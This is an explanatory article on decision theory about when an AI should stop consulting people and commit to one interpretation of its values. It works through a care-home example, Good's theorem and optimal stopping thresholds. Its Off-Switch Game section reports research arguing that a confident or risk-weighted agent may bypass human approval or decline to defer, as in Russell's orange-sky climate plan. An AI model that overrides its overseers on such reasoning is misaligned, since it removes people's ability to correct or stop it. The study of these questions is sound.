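# When an AI should stop deliberating and commit to an interpretation of its values

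## What does it mean for an AI to commit to a value interpretation?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The people who set the goal, such as "hold this room at 20 degrees" or "protect the residents' comfort", state it using their and the system's current understanding of the world. If the system's model of the world later improves, a word that used to refer to one thing may turn out to fit two. A *value interpretation* is one candidate reading of what the stated values require, given the agent's present model of the world. *Commitment* means acting on one interpretation in a way that is hard or impossible to reverse. Until it commits, the agent can keep asking people, watching what happens and thinking. At some point it has to stop, and decision theory offers several rules for when.

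Much ambiguity is less serious than this. *Alignment Games* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and generative AI, describes a client who wants a poster to appeal more to a five-year-old. The designer may use bright colours and cartoons. If the client then finds the result "too childish", the problem might be the colours, the lettering, the amount of text or the whole idea of who the audience is. People routinely resolve this by showing each other examples and contrasts, which they can do because a second poster takes little effort to make. The hard cases are those that allow only one attempt.

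### How one goal comes to have two readings

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal account of how an agent's goal can become unclear when the agent adopts a better model of the world. An agent uses a model of its environment, which de Blanc calls an ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of its actions. The model describes the states the world can be in, or the things it contains. The programmers write a utility function that gives each state a number for how good it is. If the agent later replaces its model with a better one, it faces an ontological crisis, because the utility function scores the states of the old model and not the ones the agent now believes in. In de Blanc's example, an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement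 of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, so it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to.

One way round the problem is to define the goal over the agent's own sensor readings, because these stay the same when the agent's model changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for a universal agent, does this by maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

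His own proposal is to translate between the models. Each state in the new model inherits the value of the old state it most resembles, or of a mixture of old states. If $U$ scores the old states and $\phi$ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, then a new state's score is the average of $U$ under that distribution. Resemblance means that each model, run through the translation, should reproduce the other's predictions about what follows an action and what the sensors will show.

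De Blanc tried this on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells, so "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" are no longer the same place. De Blanc thinks the right end is the most plausible reading of the goal, though he allows that, at a stretch, the agent might stand one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than expected. In the best of ten runs, his search program matched the new right end to the old one with near certainty, which preserved the goal. It split the new middle cell almost evenly between the old second cell, with probability 0.503, and the old third cell, with probability 0.496.

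That split is harmless in his example because neither middle cell had any value. But suppose the goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left. The same translation would then give the new middle cell a value of 0.503, about half as good as success, even though the programmers might have regarded it as complete success or complete failure. Averaging two interpretations can therefore produce a value that nobody holds. He also acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only models with a finite number of states, and requires too much computation for large ones.

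Better translation software would solve only part of the problem, because some of what is missing is a value judgement. The LessWrong article *ontology identification* describes an imaginary machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is carbon, and the machine's builders knew about atoms but nothing about nuclei. When the machine learns that some carbon atoms have two extra neutrons, it has to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts. A complete physical description of both kinds of carbon would not answer that question. The article compares this to the question of how much humans should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental parts that make up a person and lack others. Someone could know every relevant fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide whether the old category "person" was about the parts it has.

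According to the same article, an agent is likely to face this problem well before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, use the name "model splintering" for the wider pattern in which features or concepts shift as the world changes. *The Specification Trap* (2025) gives two AI examples. Developers train a system to value transparency, by which they mean clear explanations of its reasoning. Once systems can produce clear explanations that misdescribe how they reached an answer, "transparency" might mean either clarity or faithfulness. Similarly, "consent" might mean either explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation. The original training cannot favour either meaning, because the distinction did not exist at the time.

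For easy cases, Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default that when a valued thing turns out to consist of something else, whoever valued the thing should value what it consists of. Someone who valued warmth, for example, should go on valuing it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The default doesn't settle cases where one word has covered two things. If people had valued "warmth" and used the word for both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper, they would have to choose what to value after discovering that the two are physically different. They might value both or change their minds about one.

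### The running example: a care home

Suppose a company that runs a home for elderly people puts an AI system in charge of the building and tells it to protect the residents' "comfort". The system's first model treats comfort as a single quantity, estimated from how calm people seem, how well they sleep and how often they complain. With more data, it builds a better model that distinguishes two readings of the word. Reading A is felt ease: warmth, quiet, and freedom from pain and worry. Reading B is living as one chooses, which may include going out in the rain or keeping a cat that the neighbours dislike. The old model didn't need to separate the two because they had risen and fallen together for most residents. But a resident who is warm, calm and well rested in a room she would never have picked is comfortable only under Reading A.

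The home is due for rebuilding, and there is money to do it only once. For felt ease, the best design is open, evenly heated wards with a nurse in earshot of every bed. Living as one chooses requires separate flats with their own kitchens and front doors. Either building would suit one reading and fail the other, and there will be no money to move the walls afterwards. Choosing a plan and starting to build is therefore a commitment in the sense defined above, whereas changing the thermostat would not be.

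These numbers stay fixed throughout:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting credence in each reading | 0.5 |
| Loss from committing to the wrong reading | 100 |
| Loss from committing to the correct reading | 0 |
| Cost of one consultation | 1 |
| Chance that an answer points to the correct reading | 0.7, independently of the other answers |

The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio matters: a wrong rebuilding is as bad as a hundred consultations. The basic version also assumes that the home must be rebuilt one way or the other, so the system can't avoid the choice by leaving the home as it is forever. It doesn't count delay as a separate harm. In a real home, residents would be living in a decaying building while the system decided, and that harm would be in addition to the burden of consulting.

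*Credence* is the probability that the agent assigns to an interpretation, and its *posterior* is the credence after new evidence. The system starts with a credence of 0.5 in each reading. If it committed then, it would be wrong half the time, for an expected loss of 50. Suppose it consults a resident, whose answer favors A. The probability of such an answer is 0.7 if A is correct and 0.3 if B is, so the credence in A rises to 0.7. A second answer for A raises it to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. If the second answer favored B instead, the credence would return to 0.5. Because all answers are independent and equally reliable, the credence depends only on the difference between the number of answers for A and the number for B. Each additional answer in A's lead multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, so nine answers for A and seven for B produce the same credence as two for A and none for B.

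### What the example takes for granted

The example assumes that one of the two readings is correct and that residents' answers are evidence about which one. Neither assumption is safe in general. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) holds that human values do not define a unique, static target. If so, there may be no fact about what "comfort" required, and a credence of 0.845 in reading A would be precise but meaningless. Both readings may also matter, as with the fireplace and the chili pepper, and the best building may be a compromise. Or the residents' values may change while the system is still asking about them.

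The same paper suggests a way to keep the assumption that a correct reading exists, which is to treat alignment as a property that a system has relative to a specified target and that people can in principle test. In the care home, "correct" could mean the reading that the residents' council would endorse after a month's trial of each kind of room. One reading would then be correct, but only because somebody chose the council and the month, and a different choice might have made a different reading correct. Rules for when to stop deliberating cannot make that choice and apply only after someone has made it.

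What people say and do is incomplete evidence of what they value, and the figure of 0.7 allows for some of that. It does not allow for residents who discuss the matter at breakfast and all adopt the same opinion, or for a way of asking that steers everyone towards the same mistake. The example assumes that the answers are noisy but not systematically misleading. The questions also have to use the new distinction. *The Specification Trap* warns that fresh preference data does not help if people express it in the old vocabulary, and ten thousand past ratings of "comfort" on a scale of one to five could well fail to distinguish A from B. In the example, a consultation means a conversation that asks the resident about the difference between A and B.

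### Deferral, and the three things that can end

*Deferral* means postponing commitment in order to ask, observe, think or let a human decide. A *stopping rule* determines whether the agent keeps deferring or commits, based on what it has learned so far. Two examples are "commit after five consultations" and "commit when one interpretation reaches a credence of 0.95".

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set up nearly the same choice for assistants built on large language models. A user asks the assistant to book a flight to London but doesn't specify a budget, a departure time or any tolerance for layovers. The assistant assigns probabilities to what the user might want, and at each turn it either asks a question or commits to a final action. Its score is the usefulness of that action minus a penalty for the burden of the dialogue on the user. They argue that the decision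 should depend on the ambiguity of the request, the severity of a wrong action and the burden on the user. In the care home example, these correspond to the even credences, the loss of 100 and the penalty of 1. They use "commit" a little more broadly, for any action that ends the dialogue, including one the user could easily undo.

Their set-up deals with asking, but an agent that defers may also be doing other things, so "stop deferring" can mean any of three changes.

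Committing to an interpretation can mean that the agent stops gathering evidence. It holds its last consultation and turns off any monitoring it was using to learn about the residents.

Committing can mean that the agent stops computing. Even without new answers from residents, the agent might compare the transcripts again or simulate a week in each building. Its credence may change as a result, because a reasoner with limited time does not immediately see everything its evidence implies. This extra computation uses machine time and delays the decision, but it doesn't require more interviews.

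Committing can also mean that the agent stops leaving the decision to a human. This requires authority, which a high credence does not confer. The system could reach a credence of 0.97 in reading A, have nothing left to ask or work out, and still need the manager's signature before the builders come. The owners could also have allowed it to decide alone from the first morning, when its credence was 0.5.

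When an AI asks a person a question, it may be seeking evidence or handing over the decision. If the system consults a resident, it treats the answer as evidence and still makes the choice itself, but if it refers the plans to the manager, the manager makes the choice. *Ontology identification* advises an agent with an ambiguous goal to query its programmers, especially where the readings call for different strategies, and to avoid optimising a mixture of the readings as if it were merely unsure which was true. That query could mean consultation or referral, and a rule for when to stop one doesn't determine when to stop the other. The article adds that the agent may be unsure whom to ask, because its definition of "programmer" belongs to the same model that has just changed.

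A stopping rule can fail by letting the system commit too early or by never letting it commit. If the system builds wards after one conversation, at a credence of 0.7, it has a three in ten chance of having permanently built the wrong thing. If it keeps consulting instead, each consultation loses 1 unit of value against a possible loss of 100, so one more always seems worthwhile. By the fiftieth, it has lost as much as it could have expected to lose by choosing at random on the first day, and the home is still not rebuilt. Dong and colleagues describe the same two risks in assistants, which can either act on a guess or wear the user out with questions. Raising the standard of evidence makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Where to set it depends on how much the system can expect another answer to improve its final decision, which decision theorists call the value of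 information.

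## What does an agent gain by learning more before it commits?

To calculate the *value of information*, find the expected utility of the best action available now. Then go through each result the agent might observe, find the best action after that result, and average those values according to how probable the results are. The value of information is the difference, before subtracting what the learning costs:

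$$\text{VOI} = \sum_k p(E_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_k) \;-\; \max_a EU(a)$$

Here $E_k$ is a possible result, $p(E_k)$ is its probability, and $EU(a \mid E_k)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ once the agent has seen that result.

In the care home, committing at once has an expected loss of 50. After one consultation, the system would build whatever the answer supported and would be wrong 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 30. The first consultation therefore reduces the expected loss by 20, but consulting itself adds a loss of 1. If the system could learn which reading was correct, its loss would fall to 0, so the *value of perfect information* is 50, which is the most that any series of consultations can be worth.

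A second consultation on its own has no value for the decision if neither possible answer would make B the better choice. Suppose the first answer favoured A, so the credence in A is 0.7. The second answer agrees with probability 0.58, which raises the credence to 0.845, and disagrees with probability 0.42, which returns it to 0.5. The expected loss is 0.58 × 15.5 + 0.42 × 50 = 30, the same as before, although the answer is still evidence about the residents. Two further answers together would reduce the expected loss by 8.4, because the system would switch to B if both favoured it.

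### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under standard assumptions, the value of information is never negative. Let $a^*$ be the best action now. After any result $E_k$ the agent can still choose $a^*$, so the best action at that point must be at least as good:

$$\max_a EU(a \mid E_k) \ge EU(a^* \mid E_k)$$

Multiply both sides by $p(E_k)$ and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the value of learning first and choosing afterwards. The right side becomes the average of $a^*$'s expected utility over everything the agent might learn, which is just its expected utility now. Hence

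$$\sum_k p(E_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid E_k) \ge \max_a EU(a)$$

The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the result, as with the second consultation.

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares learning before choosing to setting taxes state by state. A government that wants the highest total income after tax will do at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one nationwide, because it could have picked the same regime for every state. The result concerns only expected value, so an agent that consults a resident may still get a misleading answer and build the wrong home.

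Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had given much the same answer in 1931. She compared two people making a long series of bets, one of whom knows more about each case. Torsell illustrates this with coins from a bag, where each coin's colour reveals its bias. A bettor who sees the colours can always place the bet she would have placed without seeing them, so her expected winnings are at least as high. Hosiasson's argument covers only this kind of repeated bet and relies on assumptions about frequencies that Good did not need.

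Frank Ramsey had the idea earlier still, in two manuscript pages from the 1920s that the philosopher Brian Skyrms found in 1986. Ramsey drew a curve of how well someone can expect to do at each level of credence. In the care home, the equivalent is a graph of the smallest expected loss against the credence in A. It is shaped like a tent, with 0 at both ends and a peak of 50 in the middle. Evidence can move the credence up or down, but the expected change is zero. At the peak, a move in either direction lowers the loss, so the first answer reduces the expected loss. From 0.7, an answer leads to 0.5 or 0.845, which are on the same straight side of the tent, so the average loss stays at 30.

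### What follows for deferral

An agent has a reason to commit early only if learning or waiting has a downside, or if one of Good's assumptions fails. Otherwise, the next answer will at worst leave its choice unchanged.

The more familiar reason is that evidence may not be free. Ahmed and Salow count evidence as free only if getting it takes no money or time and forgoes no opportunities, which is a demanding condition. In the care home, each consultation is a burden and, in a fuller version of the case, delay does harm. The credence at which the system should stop depends on how this burden and harm compare with the value of further answers.

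Good's theorem can apply to thinking as well as asking. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms considers an agent that expects no new observations and will only keep reflecting. The theorem still holds if the agent trusts its reflection, meaning, for example, that its present credence in a claim is 0.8 on the supposition that reflection would bring that credence to 0.8. So if computation took no time or other resources, the care home system would have no more reason to stop rereading its transcripts than to stop interviewing.

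The proof also assumes that learning leaves the available actions and their results unchanged. Skyrms illustrates a failure of this assumption with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it's time to light it, he says he is sure it's dry because he lit it earlier to check. A month's trial of the wards could go wrong in a similar way if it changed what the residents wanted. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would be foolish to look up the murderer first.

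Another assumption is that the agent can tell which result it has observed. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone glancing at an unmarked clock whose hand can point in 60 directions. The person can judge the hand's position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, they can't rule out 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. If the hand is at an even number, two of the three possibilities are odd. Someone who can bet on odd or even after looking would therefore choose the wrong one every time, and can know this before looking. This case is unusual, but it shows that imprecise evidence can be worse than none if the agent can't correct for the imprecision.

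### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), used similar reasoning to argue that an uncertain machine has an incentive to let people switch it off. Their game has a robot and a human. The robot moves first and can do one of three things:

- It can bypass the human and take an action, which gives the human a utility of $U_a$.
- It can switch itself off, which gives 0.
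- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for $U_a$, or switches the robot off, for 0.

The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it doesn't know $U_a$, the action's utility to the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats $U_a$ as a random draw whose result only the human knows. If the human allows the action when $U_a$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of $E[\max(U_a, 0)]$. Without the human, the robot can expect at most $\max(E[U_a], 0)$. Waiting is never worse, for the same reason as in Good's proof, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could either help or harm.

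*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Sven Neth, 2025) works through the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of the game, in which a robot assistant, Rob, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, her utility from it could be anything from -40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case her average utility is 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

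Now suppose Rob is more confident, and the range is from -10 to 90. Booking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but the gain has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The gain is the average harm that Alice would prevent by refusing: 0.4 × 20 in the first case and 0.1 × 5 in the second. It shrinks quickly with confidence because bad outcomes become rarer and milder. If asking took time that Alice valued at 1, Rob should ask in the first case and book in the second. A robot with no uncertainty would gain nothing from asking, even if asking took no time, which is the problem of fully updated deference.

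### Why an uncertain agent might still refuse to wait

Neth argues that the guarantee of deference depends on assumptions that real AI agents may not meet, such as that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theorists think it can be reasonable to give extra weight to bad outcomes, as risk-weighted utility theory allows. An agent that does so may avoid free evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

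If the only choices were a right and a wrong building, the care home system would still want to consult, since even a risk-averse agent prefers a higher chance of being right. A third plan can change this. Suppose the right building scores 100, the wrong one scores 0, and a compromise scores 70 under either reading. The system's credence in A is 0.7, and it uses a risk-weighted rule that squares the chance of scoring at least a given amount. The wards, which are the right building under A, are then worth 0.7² × 100 = 49. The compromise is worth 70, so the system prefers it.

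If the system could consult one more resident for free, it would build the wards after an answer for A, because 0.845² × 100 is about 71, which is more than the compromise's 70. It would build the compromise after an answer for B. Before the system asks, this plan has a 0.91 chance of scoring at least 70 and a 0.49 chance of scoring 100. Its risk-weighted value is 0.91² × 70 + 0.49² × 30, or about 65, which is less than 70, so the system builds the compromise without asking. An agent that maximised expected utility would value the plan at 78.4 and ask.

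The premise that fails here is what Ahmed and Salow call the independence axiom. Roughly, if you prefer one lottery ticket to another, you should also prefer a gamble that offers the first ticket as its prize to an otherwise identical gamble that offers the second. Ahmed and Salow do not decide whether rationality requires this. If it doesn't, the system isn't making a mistake by its own standards when it stops out of caution. But it still stops too early for anyone who wanted it to find out what the residents meant.

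Good's theorem also requires the agent to have precise credences. An agent with little evidence might instead have a range of probabilities. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* gives an example in which free information widens such an agent's range. The agent puts Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup between 0.1 and 0.9, and someone tosses a fair coin. Let F be the claim that either Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or Germany loses and it lands tails. Before the agent sees the coin, F has a probability of exactly 0.5, whatever Germany's chances are. If the coin lands heads, F is true exactly when Germany wins, so its probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the coin lands tails.

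Suppose the agent must choose between a bet that pays €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false, and a certain loss of €0.50. Before seeing the coin, it values the bet at 0 and takes it. After seeing the coin, the bet could be worth as little as -€0.80, so an agent that judges options by their worst expected value accepts the certain loss. The agent can predict this, so it prefers not to look and commits too early, because its own rule would lead it to a bad decision if it looked. Designers could avoid this by choosing a different rule. Ahmed and Salow note that some rules for imprecise credences may preserve a weak version of Good's theorem.

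The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its credences correctly, by the same rule that took the care home system from 0.5 to 0.7. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a reasonable agent should have some doubt about this. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so an AI will at best approximate it, and any physical system can malfunction.

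Neth imagines Ann, who may bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large bet wins $2 or loses $10. Without more information, she can't expect to gain by betting. If she sees the first toss and updates correctly, she will think the second has a two in three chance of landing the same way, and she will make the small bet, which is worth a third of a dollar on average. But she thinks there is a probability ε that she will overreact and make the large bet, which she now expects would lose $2 on average. Seeing the first toss is therefore worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε dollars to her, which is negative if ε is greater than 1/7. Neth proves that, as long as an agent's possible errors are unrelated to which action is best, any such doubt makes free information harmful for some set of options.

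How much doubt justifies refusing to learn depends on the decision. Suppose the care home system, before its first consultation, thinks there is a probability ε that it will read the answer backwards. Its expected loss after consulting is 30 + 40ε, which is lower than the expected loss of 50 without consulting as long as ε is less than one half. It should therefore consult even if it is quite unreliable. An agent that refuses to learn stops too early if its doubts are exaggerated. If they are accurate, it is right to stop, and its designers should fix the way it updates.

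### When the human's answer is unreliable

Neth's remaining objection applies even to an agent that meets all of Good's assumptions. The Off-Switch Game's guarantee assumes that Alice approves the hotel only if she really prefers it. In practice, Rob may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Neth returns to the case where her utility is between -10 and 90 and supposes that her answer is wrong with probability ε. The expected value of deferring is then

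$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob should skip the question if Alice's error rate, ε, is above about 1.2%. At an error rate of 2%, for example, deferring is worth 39.68. When the range was from -40 to 60, deferring was worth 18 − 26ε and booking without asking was worth 10, so Rob should have deferred unless Alice was wrong more than about 31% of the time. Rob will tolerate less error from Alice as it becomes more confident.

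This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring requires Rob to do what Alice says, while learning does not. If Rob only listened and kept the decision for itself, the information could not lower its expected payoff. With a 2% error rate, it would then book the hotel even after hearing her refuse, because it would think a mistaken refusal likely enough. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends Good's theorem to uncertain evidence, so noise alone does not make free learning harmful. For example, the residents in the care home are wrong 30% of the time, and the first consultation is still worth 20.

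Referring the decision to the care home's manager, by contrast, can be worse than acting alone by the system's own estimate. Suppose the manager would choose the right building nine times in ten, regardless of what the residents have told the system. Referral then has an expected loss of 10. Once A leads by three answers, the system's credence in A is about 0.93, and acting alone has an expected loss of about 7. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) recasts the Off-Switch Game as this kind of choice, in which the agent weighs trust in its own belief against trust in a sometimes irrational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In Neth's example, Rob is uncertain and books anyway, so uncertainty may not be enough.

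An agent arguably should not always defer to people who make mistakes, and Neth accepts that Rob is acting rationally given what it believes. The same calculation may rightly lead Rob to stop asking if its initial credences, or prior, are reasonable, but will make it stop too early if they are strange. The off-switch argument was attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly if the robot always deferred. When signals are unreliable, they have to give it a good prior instead, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard. He adapts another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent that was confident enough in the plan, and slightly unsure that it would learn what people really wanted, could go ahead without asking.

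## When is it optimal to stop and commit?

Each consultation in the care home subtracts 1 from the total value, so eventually another one isn't worthwhile. The system can't find that point by valuing answers one at a time, because the second answer is worth nothing on its own but can be worth getting if a third may follow. One-step look-ahead compares committing now with committing after exactly one more piece of evidence, so it would stop after the first answer, at a credence of 0.7. It is better to compare committing now with asking once more while keeping the option to ask again.

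### The recursive comparison

The statistician Abraham Wald started the theory of optimal stopping in the 1940s with his work on tests that examine data one item at a time. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook chapter, defines a stopping problem by a sequence of observations and a payoff for stopping after each one. This definition covers a homeowner deciding whether to accept an offer and an editor deciding whether to proofread a manuscript again.

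Let $V(p)$ be the lowest total loss that the care home system can expect from now on if its credence in A is $p$. The total includes the consultations it has yet to hold as well as the risk of the wrong building. Then

$$V(p) = \min\Big\{\,100\,\min(p,\,1-p),\;\; 1 + P(a)\,V(p_a) + P(b)\,V(p_b)\Big\}$$

If the system commits now, it builds for the more likely reading, and its expected loss is 100 times its credence in the other. If it asks, it loses 1 and gets an answer favoring A with probability $P(a)$ or B with probability $P(b)$. Its credence moves to $p_a$ or $p_b$, and it then faces the same choice again, which is why $V$ appears on both sides of the equation.

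Past consultations don't appear in the equation, because the resources they used are gone whatever the system does next. Its decision should therefore depend only on its current credence.

### Why the answer is a threshold

Under a *threshold rule*, the AI commits when its credence in one interpretation reaches a set level. Wald's 1947 version balanced two kinds of statistical error. Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick solved the version with credences and losses in 1949. *Applications. Markov Models*, a later chapter of the same textbook, proves that a threshold rule is optimal here.

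The proof again uses the tent-shaped graph of the loss from committing now. The curve for $V$ can't rise above the tent, since the system can always commit immediately. The curve also never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two credences the system starts with. By Good's reasoning, seeing how the coin landed can't raise the system's expected loss. So the average of $V$ at the two credences, which is the line's height at the average credence, is never more than $V$ there.

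Suppose that committing to A is optimal at some credence $b$, so the curve touches the tent there. The curve also touches the tent at a credence of 1, where the loss is 0. Between those points the side of the tent is a straight line. The curve can't go above or below that line, so it must follow it. So if the system should commit to A at $b$, it should also commit to A at every higher credence. The same argument works for B at the other end, which leaves a single interval in the middle where the system should keep asking.

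The two thresholds stay the same however long the system has been asking, but they needn't be symmetrical. Suppose that building flats when the residents needed felt ease would lose 1,000, because frail people would fall where no nurse could hear them, while wrongly building wards would still lose 100. The system should then commit to wards when A leads by four answers, but to flats only when B leads by seven.

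### Solving the care home

In the basic example, where both errors lose 100, the system only has to choose one number, the lead $k$ at which it commits. Each answer in the lead multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the probability of error when it stops is

$$e_k = \frac{1}{1+(7/3)^k}$$

The expected number of consultations is the average lead at stopping divided by the average change in the lead per answer. Each answer moves the lead towards the correct reading by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. When the system stops, the correct reading is $k$ answers ahead with probability $1-e_k$ and $k$ answers behind with probability $e_k$, so its average lead is $k(1-2e_k)$. The expected number of consultations is therefore $k(1-2e_k)/0.4$.

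| Required lead | Credence at commitment | Expected loss from error | Expected consultations | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 31.0 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 15.5 | 3.4 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 7.3 | 6.4 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 0.967 | 3.3 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 1.4 | 12.1 | 13.6 |

The best rule is to commit at a lead of four, when the credence is 0.967, which leaves a 3.3% chance of building the wrong home. Waiting for a lead of five would lower that chance, but it would take 2.8 more consultations on average and reduce the expected loss from errors by the equivalent of only 1.8 consultations.

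The recursive equation confirms this. At a lead of three, committing has an expected loss of 7.3, and continuing until one reading leads by four has an expected loss of 6.2, so the system should ask again. At a lead of four, committing has an expected loss of 3.3, compared with 3.9 for asking again. The table also shows that expected loss changes little near the minimum. A threshold of three or five instead of four would add about 1 unit, whereas a threshold of one would add more than 18.

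About a quarter of the time, the first four answers agree and the system stops there. In other runs, the lead goes back and forth and the system consults many more residents. The threshold rule is efficient because the number of consultations depends on the answers. A system that fixed the number in advance and followed the majority would need 19 consultations, about twice the threshold rule's average, to get the error down to 3.3%.

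*Risk-Limiting Bayesian Polling Audits for Two Candidate Elections* (2019) uses the same property to check election results by sampling ballots. Wald's test needs the smallest sample of any test with the same error limits, but this is guaranteed only if the true vote count has just two possible values. In the care home, the corresponding assumption is that answers favour the correct reading exactly 70% of the time.

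Engineers now apply the same rule to language models' answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) calls it "first-to-ahead-by-k" voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks are moved between three pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. For each move, the system asks a model repeatedly until one answer leads the others by $k$, then makes that move. If the model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, a lead of three gives about a one in three chance of finishing without a mistake, and a lead of four raises this to about 99%. The paper reports that the system completed the task with no errors.

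A designer can also start from an acceptable error rate instead of a loss. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) considers a rule that accepts one of two answers once its posterior reaches a level set by a tolerance α, and proves that the chance of accepting the wrong one is at most a constant times α, however many samples the rule takes. But to choose α, the designer still needs to know how harmful an error would be and how much of a burden each question is.

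### What moves the threshold

The best lead depends only on the ratio of the loss from a wrong building to the cost of one consultation, and it rises slowly with that ratio. If the ratio is below 5, the system should not ask at all, and if it is 10, the system should commit after one answer. A lead of four is best for ratios between about 73 and 152. The best lead is seven at a ratio of 1,000 and ten at 10,000.

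The required lead grows by roughly three for each tenfold increase in the stakes because every extra answer in the lead multiplies the odds. As a result, when the loss from a wrong building rises from 100 to 10,000, the total expected loss only a little more than doubles, from 12.6 to 27.1. However, the system does this by reaching a credence of 0.9998, which means little unless the answers are independent.

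The timing of payments also matters. Lehrer and Wang (2023), in *The Value of Information in Stopping Problems*, study someone who must choose when to take an irreversible action and can first buy information from a provider. They find that the provider can earn the most by charging a single fee at the start. A buyer charged for each answer may stop too early to avoid further charges, while one who has already paid for everything can keep learning. If most of the effort of consulting in the care home went into setting up a residents' panel, the system should therefore set a higher threshold for committing once the panel existed. But if each conversation tires a resident, that burden recurs and no payment scheme will remove it.

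The table below shows how the best rule changes with accuracy, the chance that an answer points to the correct reading. The loss is still 100 and the cost is 1.

| Accuracy of an answer | Best lead | Chance of building correctly | Expected consultations | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.988 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.80 | 3 | 0.985 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.967 | 9.3 | 12.6 |
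| 0.60 | 4 | 0.835 | 13.4 | 29.9 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.599 | 4.0 | 44.1 |

As the answers get worse, the system becomes less likely to build correctly, and the number of consultations first rises and then falls. The system needs only a few good answers to reach a useful credence, but more if the answers are moderately poor. If they are very poor, it would need so many that it does better to ask a few people and accept a large risk of error. If accuracy is below 0.51, even the first answer is worth less than 1, so the system should choose without consulting anyone.

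In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) proves the general result for a continuous version of Wald's problem, in which evidence arrives as a steady signal mixed with noise. As the signal gets weaker relative to the noise, accuracy always falls, while expected stopping time rises to a single peak and then falls. Similarly, a student who hands in an exam early may have found it easy or given up. So an observer can't tell from an AI's quick commitment whether the question was clear or hopeless.

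Lehrer and Wang reach a compatible conclusion. Better information widens the range of credences at which waiting is optimal, but it also moves the credence faster, so it can make the wait longer or shorter.

Gonçalves notes that his result assumes the agent can to some extent recognise how difficult the problem is. Suppose the answers in the care home are right only 55% of the time, and the system still waits for a lead of four, as it would with better answers. It will consult about 15 people on average and build correctly only 69% of the time, and its total expected loss will be 46.2 instead of 44.1. The extra loss is small here, but the system will also estimate that it is 96.7% likely to be right if it hasn't noticed that the answers are poor.

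### When the cost of delay grows with the stakes

So far we have counted only the resources used in the consultation itself. The *cost of delay* is what is lost by not having committed yet, apart from the resources spent on asking or thinking. In the care home example, the cost of delay is higher if the new building would be much better than the old one.

More important decisions therefore deserve more thought only if the loss from delay doesn't grow at the same rate as the stakes. Suppose that waiting for an answer loses 1% of whatever depends on the decision, and that asking has no other significant downside. If a wrong building loses 100, waiting for an answer loses 1, and if it loses 1,000, waiting loses 10. The ratio is 100 in both cases, so the best lead is four in both.

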